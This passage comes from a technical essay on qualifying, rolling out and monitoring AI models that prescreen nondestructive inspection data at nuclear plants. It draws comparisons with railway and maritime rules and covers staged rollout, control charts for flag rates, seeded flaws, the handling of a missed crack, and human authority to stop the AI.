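The proportion of flaws is also unrealistic. Under the rules Hjern describes, an analyst's test normally has twice as much defect-free length as defective length. In the example inspection, only one flag in 158 is a defect, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Matching that ratio with ten flaws would take 1,580 flags, or about 26 hours of reading at a minute each. As a compromise, a body could add several hundred false flags from real plant data and spread the test over a few shifts.

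No trial can qualify a model to find damage that nobody has thought of. ENIQ distinguishes between inspections for defects already found in similar components, inspections for defects that engineers postulate, and general surveillance with no particular defect in mind. It says that qualification is impossible when nobody can specify the defect's type and position. People who read all the data from such an inspection may notice something strange. An operator who lets a model discard most of those data gives up that chance, and qualification cannot show that the loss is acceptable.

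ENIQ recommends that certificates for people expire, but certificates for procedures and equipment can stay valid indefinitely if nothing changes. A frozen model counts as software, so its certificate need not expire, even though the model has taken over part of the analyst's job. ENIQ requires the evidence to be updated when experience at the plant contradicts it. But when AI prescreens the data, people will learn of very few misses unless the operator looks for them. Retesting the model by a fixed date, with new flaws and recent plant data, would be a sensible addition.

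### Does a backup need qualification?

EPRI and ENIQ disagree about whether models that only support people need qualification. EPRI's 2022 brief lists four uses that it says do not: helping a utility check its contractor's results, estimating how many reviewers the next outage will need, deciding which components to inspect first, and familiarising examiners with a component's condition. EPRI repeated in 2025 that a utility can use the model as a backup once its staff are trained. ENIQ had taken the opposite position in 2021, because even a supporting model can sway people.

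EPRI's case is strongest when the official analysts read all the data and submit their report before anyone runs the model. Even a useless model can't remove a finding at that point, and a decent one may catch a crack the analysts missed. Requiring a full qualification could delay an inexpensive and mostly beneficial check.

But some of the uses on EPRI's list are meant to influence people. An examiner who studies the model's flags from the last outage will probably check those places more carefully and others less carefully. This is a form of automation bias, even if the model never analyzes the new data. A poor choice of inspection order does harm only if time runs out or staff hurry through the later components.

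The larger problem is that AI introduced as a backup can gradually replace human examiners. EPRI says that its approach supports the independent second review the industry requires, and could reduce the number of qualified examiners. Suppose two people each find 90% of defects and miss independently. Out of 1,000 defects, both miss 10. If the second person reads only flags from a good model and finds 85.5%, the pair misses about 15. If the model flags only half the defects, the pair misses 55, because the second person now catches 45 of the 100 defects the first misses instead of 90.

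In most cases, an operator can decide whether a model needs testing by asking whether anyone will read less data, look elsewhere or withdraw a finding because of it. If so, somebody has to test how well the model works in that role, though the test needn't be as demanding as the one for prescreening. ENIQ allows anything from a short statement of capability, based on existing evidence, to blind trials on full-size test pieces. A short statement would suit a backup model that runs only after the official report is final, but the utility would still have to write down what the model can't detect.

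### The position in the United States

American plants follow Section XI of the code published by ASME, the mechanical engineers' society. Appendix VIII of that section requires teams to demonstrate ultrasonic examinations on flawed samples, not just follow prescribed steps. According to EPRI Journal (2026), ASME published the appendix in 1989 and utilities had until 1997 to comply fully. The utilities chose EPRI to run a shared programme, the Performance Demonstration Initiative, which held its first qualifications in 1994.

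EPRI runs the programme that qualifies American inspections and also helped to develop the reactor head model. Its expertise suits it to both jobs, but an organisation shouldn't judge its own product. Separate staff for the two jobs, test flaws hidden from the model's developers and an outside assessor would make a pass more convincing.

The rules for AI are still being developed. The NRC (2025) agenda for a January meeting with the industry included an update on AI in the ASME code. A year later, the NRC (2026) agenda listed an industry talk on a qualification protocol and a talk on the agency's perspective. According to a presentation on NRC-sponsored research, the work is meant in part to give the agency a technical basis for reviewing code changes and relief requests, in which a plant asks to depart from the code. The NRC is also assessing how its existing rules apply to nuclear uses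 of AI in general.

EPRI says that regulators support the current uses, which keep analysts involved, but that analysis without any human review would need much more evidence and changes to the rules. Prescreening falls between these two cases because an analyst takes part in the inspection but no person reviews most of the records. A rule that requires "human review" could permit or forbid prescreening, depending on whether the requirement applies to the inspection as a whole or to each record. The NRC and ASME should specify which they mean.

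### Guidance outside nuclear power

ASTM's guide E3327 covers software that helps people find defects in digital X-ray images. It applies only to fixed systems and, like ENIQ's guidance, does not cover models that keep learning in service.

Lloyd's Register, which sets and checks technical standards for ships, raises questions about data quality, validation, explainability and cybersecurity in its guidance on AI. It holds qualified people responsible for the inspection's outcome. That gives shipowners someone to hold to account, but a surveyor can't personally vouch for thousands of images they haven't seen. The reliability of the surveyor's signature depends on the evidence about the defects the model misses, so the surveyor should see that evidence and be free to refuse to sign.

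### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Inspection software could qualify in two ways. It could be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product laws that require an outside body to assess that product. It could also be a safety component in the management and operation of certain infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

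A model that screens a reactor or a gas pipeline for cracks might qualify under the second heading, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. But a developer could argue that software used during an outage to read stored data isn't a component of the running plant. Railways are not on the infrastructure list, and for aircraft and rail products the EU has to write the requirements into separate sector laws. The same kind of software could therefore be high-risk at a power station but not in a railway workshop.

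The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as improving the result of a finished human task or preparing for a human assessment. A check that runs after analysts finish their report fits this exemption fairly well. In the example, no human assesses the 97,000 unflagged records after prescreening, although a vendor might still describe prescreening as preparation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. It doesn't require a person to read every record, so prescreening could comply.

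A reviewer can correct a mistaken flag far more easily than a missing one. For reviewers to oversee unflagged records, a developer would at least have to let them open those records, see their scores and lower the threshold for flagging. Reviewers would also need to know which kinds of defect the model tends to miss.

These duties don't start until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A model sold before then and left unchanged could stay outside Article 14 for years, so a plant that wants those safeguards should put them in its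 contract with the vendor.

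## How should AI triage be introduced, monitored and stopped?

A model that has passed qualification can still perform badly at a particular plant, so an operator should reduce human reading in stages and be ready to restore it. No regulator or standards body appears to have published a full sequence of stages for AI triage, so the four below are a proposal that draws on reactor, railway and medical practice. The numbers for the example inspection are invented.

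| Stage | What people read | Question | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen trial | Everything, without the AI's results | Does the model work on this plant's data? | It processes all usable records and flags at least 92 of 93 seeded flaws | It fails: return it to the developer |
| 2. Comparison | One team reads everything and another reads only the flags | Does reading only the flags find as many defects? | The second team reports at least 82 of 93 new seeded flaws, with no serious miss | The model fails on this plant's data: stage 1 |
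| 3. Flags plus a large audit | All flags and 10,000 unflagged records | Does the process still work when nobody reads the rest? | Three inspections pass without a serious miss or a failed check | A serious miss or an unexplained change in flags: stage 2 |
| 4. Flags plus a smaller audit | All flags and at least 3,000 unflagged records | Do problems still come to light with less reading? | There is no further stage | As in stage 3 |

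In the first stage, only an engineer outside the analysis team sees the AI's flags. The engineer checks them after the analysts have filed their report but before the component returns to service, so that nobody ignores a real crack for the sake of the trial. EPRI's field trials in the United States also ran separately from the formal inspections, according to EPRI Journal.

The first stage also measures the analysts, who read the same seeded flaws without knowing which they are. If they find 80%, the team that reads only flagged data in the second stage should have to show that it finds at least 80% too. Reporting at least 82 of 93 seeded flaws would show this with 95% confidence. A process that finds 90% of flaws would pass this test nearly four times in five. The seeded flaws make defects almost six times as common as usual, so both teams will probably do better than they would in ordinary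 work.

The third stage needs a definition of a serious miss, such as missing any crack at or above the size that the inspection must find. Without one, missing a single tiny crack could end the stage. If the model misses one defect per inspection, as expected, an audit of 10,000 records has about a 10% chance of including that defect. Over three inspections, there is about a 28% chance that at least one audit includes a missed defect, even though the model is performing as expected.

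Even if three audits found no missed defects, the AI could still have missed up to about 29 while flagging 57, so its sensitivity could be as low as 66%. The operator therefore has to base the decision to shrink the audit mainly on the AI's results on the seeded flaws. The operator could cut the audit from 10,000 records to 5,000 and then 3,000, but should not end it, because the seeded flaws cover only the kinds of damage that somebody thought of.

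### Criteria that familiarity can't change

The analysts at Ringhals became confident in the model within several days. In the example inspection, analysts who read 5,000 records a day would come across about three defects in three days. A model that flags only half of all defects would have a one-in-eight chance of flagging all three, in which case the analysts would see no misses. The operator should therefore write down the pass marks, the definition of a serious miss and the conditions for going back before anyone sees the results.

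American railways offer a recent example of conditions fixed in advance, though for automated measurement of track geometry, such as the distance between the rails, rather than AI triage. In December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed railroads to cut visual track inspections from two a week to one if they also measure the geometry automatically at least once a month. The industry had asked for two visual inspections a month. To keep the reduced schedule, a railroad must have no more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 of the more serious kind. If it exceeds either limit, it must return to the normal inspection frequency from the next inspection week until its figures are back within the limits. The industry had proposed allowing two consecutive months of failure first. Each railroad also chooses in advance how to group its lines for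 the calculation and can change the groups only once a year, so it can't hide a bad line by moving it into a better group.

These limits measure the condition of the track, so a broken instrument that detected nothing would satisfy both. The agency can notice such a fault from railroads' reports, which must state whether the system was working during each inspection, or by running its own vehicles over the same track and comparing the results. An operator who copies the scheme for AI triage needs a minimum for seeded flaws detected as well as a maximum for problems found.

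The weekly visual inspection also protects against hazards that the instruments don't measure. A letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025) quotes the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, as saying that automated inspections should not replace an inspector who physically examines the track. Auditing records the AI didn't flag serves a similar purpose in triage, but the auditor sees only what the probe recorded.

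The Federal Railroad Administration also points out that a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections can't use its data to show that fewer would be safe. The same limit applies to triage. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the railroad became eligible in August to reduce human inspections on its line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, but had not done so in the region by the end of October. The safety record for that period, which includes two derailments near the city, is therefore not evidence for or against reduced inspection.

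The first two stages of the triage plan may not show how reviewers and managers will behave once nobody reads the records the AI screens out. The operator eventually has to try the real arrangement, and can limit the risk by starting with components where a missed defect does little harm. BNSF, another railroad, began in 2018 with seven stretches of track totalling 1,348 miles, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. CSX started on a larger scale, with a July 2026 plan covering about 3,000 route miles, including some of its busiest lines, according to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) by BMWE, the track workers' union.

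### False calls as an early warning

ENIQ recommends watching the false call rate closely because sound metal is much more common than defects. On an average day in the example, the model has about 4,999 chances to make a false call and one to miss a defect, so if unfamiliar data make it perform worse, extra false calls can appear within hours.

The rate can also fall when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on ultrasonic images from one setup and tested it on images from another:

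| Change between training and testing | Flawed images flagged | Sound images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| A different type of probe, on three other specimens | 0% | 0% |
| Beam angle from 45° to 60° or 70° | 0% | 0% |
| Beam angle from 60° to 70° | 2% | 0% |
| Beam angle from 60° to 45° | 99% | 84% |
| Beam angle from 70° to 60° | 100% | 97% |
| Beam angle from 70° to 45° | 80% | 4% |

The angle tests used a single plate with four saw cuts, so the exact percentages mean little. But in five of the six rows the network flagged either almost nothing or almost everything, and nobody could have predicted which from the size of the change. Monitoring therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper limit on how much the network flags.

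### A control chart for flags

A control chart plots a daily count against limits that ordinary variation rarely exceeds. With *n* records a day and a flag rate *f*, the expected number of flags is *n* × *f* and the standard deviation is

√(*n* × *f* × (1 − *f*)).

For 5,000 records a day and a 3% flag rate, the expected number of flags is 150 a day, with a standard deviation of about 12.1. Limits set three standard deviations either side of 150 are about 114 and 186. If nothing has changed, the daily count should fall outside them on roughly one day in 370.

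This formula assumes that records are flagged independently of one another. One noisy weld can produce flags in dozens of neighbouring records, so the daily count will vary more than the formula predicts. The operator should calculate the real standard deviation from the first two stages. If it is 25 flags, the limits become 75 and 225. Components with different normal flag rates need separate charts, or the count will jump whenever the crew moves to a different component.

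With the original limits, a rise in the flag rate from 3% to 4% would trigger an alarm on the first day about 83% of the time. A rise to 3.3% would trigger one on only about 4% of days, so it could easily go undetected for the whole 20-day inspection. A running total is better at detecting small changes. Over ten days, the expected total is 1,500 and the upper limit is about 1,614. A model with a 3.3% flag rate would average 1,650, which is above that limit.

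Such a chart cannot show that the model is finding defects, because a model that missed every defect in the example would produce only about one fewer flag a day.

### Other daily checks

Data quality should have its own chart showing the share of records that are missing, noisy or unlike the test data. The software can calculate much of this before the model runs. In *Self- and Domain-Awareness for Machine Learning in NDE and SHM*, Fakih, Wilcox and colleagues train an ensemble of models to estimate how uncertain an inspection result is and to detect bad or unfamiliar input.

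Seeded flaws are the most direct check on detection. Suppose the software inserts three a day and the model normally flags 95% of them. The model will miss one about every seven days, so a single miss is no reason to suspend triage. Two or more misses on the same day would be a reasonable condition for suspending it, because that should happen only about once in 140 days. If detection fell to 50%, it would happen on half of all days.

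The number of seeded flaws each reviewer dismisses, the time they spend on a flag and the reasons they give are more informative than the share of all flags they dismiss. That share should be about 149 out of 150 anyway. If "weld shrinkage" suddenly accounts for twice as many dismissals as before, someone from another team should reread those records. The welds may have changed, or reviewers may be wrongly attributing a new kind of crack to shrinkage.

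The operator should also break down all these results by probe, camera and site. Suppose two probes each supply 2,500 records and 75 flags a day. One develops a fault and its flags drop to 20, while a noisy cable raises the other's to 130. The total is still 150, but each probe's count is far outside its limits of about 49 and 101.

### Which changes need new tests

When the model, its settings, the equipment or the component changes, people should read the affected records until the new combination has passed a test. The minimum tests below are also a proposal.

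| Change | Minimum test before relying on unflagged results |
|---|---|
| New model version | New hidden flaws and data from past inspections, plus requalification where the rules require it |
| Higher threshold | Detection of known flaws at the new threshold |
| Lower threshold | A check that reviewers can handle the extra flags |
| New probe, camera or beam angle | Known flaws scanned with the new equipment |
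| New software for preparing the data | The same raw data through the old and new software, with a comparison of every score |
| New component design, material or repair | Known flaws in that design or repair |
| New review screen or instructions | Seeded flaws given to reviewers in normal work |

Lowering the threshold is the safest change because the model will still flag every record it flagged before. Seemingly harmless changes in data preparation may cause the model to miss flaws. When Sun and colleagues left out the step that crops the images, the network flagged nothing on two of three specimens, even in images that showed flaws. An ordinary software update could remove such a step without any change to the model.

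Retraining a model on local data conflicts with its qualification, which covers only the frozen version. Sun and colleagues say that a retrained model will probably need requalification, and that someone still has to define how much retraining should trigger it.

Their results support a cautious rule. One network flagged nearly every image of a plate with four saw cuts, including 99% of the sound ones. After the researchers retrained it with data from another specimen, it flagged only 22% of the sound images, but it also flagged only 46% of the images of one cut, down from all of them. Retraining was still an improvement, because the first network was useless for triage, but an operator who looked only at false calls would have overlooked the drop in detection.

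The practical solution is to retrain the model between outages and run the new version alongside the old one at the next inspection, keeping the new version's results hidden, as in the first stage. The operator should keep the old version installed so that it can switch back if the new one fails in service.

### What to do after a miss

Suppose that on day 12 of the example inspection, an auditor finds a crack 3 mm deep beside a dent, in a record that the AI didn't flag. The operator could respond as follows:

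1. **Stop relying on the result for similar records.** On the same day, the operator stops accepting any unflagged record with a dent. The model has already screened 2,400 of these and will meet about 1,600 more, so people read all 4,000, which costs $20,000. The operator doesn't wait for a second probe to confirm the crack, because reading can begin at once and stop if the crack turns out to be a false alarm.
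2. **Search the earlier data.** Engineers look for the same signal in unflagged records from past inspections and from other units that used this model version. They start with the dents whose signals most resemble the missed one, then read a random sample of the others in case the resemblance is a poor guide. They also tell the vendor, who can warn other plants.
3. **Test whether people would have seen it.** The operator hides the record among ordinary ones and gives them to ten analysts who don't know about the crack. Asking people who know where it is would prove little, because a crack is much easier to see once somebody has pointed it out.
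4. **Decide whether to inspect again.** If most of the analysts find the crack, people can look for others like it in the stored data. If only one or two do, rereading can't clear the other units, and they need a new scan with a different kind of probe.
5. **Set the conditions for resuming.** The operator either sends every dent to a person permanently or takes a new model through the stages for records with dents.

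The third step also shows why the crack was missed. If eight of the ten analysts recognise it, prescreening probably screened out a defect that a full reading would have found, though with only ten analysts, the true share who would recognise it could still be just under half. If only one recognises it, withdrawing the AI wouldn't solve the problem, because the inspection method is weak near dents.

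The timing of a new inspection depends on how fast the cracks grow. Suppose another unit went through the same screening a year ago, its next outage is in six months, and a crack in it must not be deeper than 5 mm. If the model missed a 3 mm crack and such cracks grow by 1 mm a year, the crack will be 4.5 mm deep at the outage. If they grow by 1.5 mm a year, it will be about 5.3 mm deep, which is over the limit. Unless engineers can rule out the faster rate, they should read that unit's stored data now and bring the inspection forward if they still can't tell whether the model missed a crack.

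After adding a missed crack to the training data, the operator needs to test the retrained model on new flaws near dents. Testing it on the same crack is not enough, because the model will probably flag an example it was trained on but may still miss the next crack.

### Keeping the ability to read everything

If each reviewer reads 400 records in a shift, one reviewer can check the example's 150 daily flags in less than half a shift. Reading all 5,000 daily records takes 13 reviewers. An operator who has kept only four reviewers would need about nine weeks to read data that arrived in 20 days, and would be under great pressure to switch the AI back on. Plants affected by the analyst shortage that PNNL warns of have the strongest reason to adopt triage, but may also be least able to stop using it.

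The operator can reserve analysts through a contract or share them with other plants, but should check that several plants wouldn't need the same people at once, which could happen if a widely used model had a fault. The operator should also decide which records people would read first and how long the outage could be extended.

The analysts need practice as well. An audit of 3,000 records divided among 13 people gives each about 230, or little more than half a shift of work per inspection. That is probably too little to maintain their skill, especially since almost all of those records contain no flaws. They should also read complete sets of old data with known flaws, without AI, and take a test on them before each outage.

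Finally, the operator has to name the people who can stop the AI. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) include roles and responsibilities in the assessment of such a system. A sensible arrangement would let the lead analyst on any shift suspend triage immediately, without permission from the outage manager, whose job is to keep the work on schedule. Restarting it should need the agreement of the lead analyst and an inspection engineer who doesn't report to that manager.

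A lead analyst should be able to stop triage because the data look strange, even if no rule has been broken and no chart has crossed its limit. Similarly, the Federal Railroad Administration can pause a railroad's reduced inspections over a safety concern even if the railroad has met every condition.
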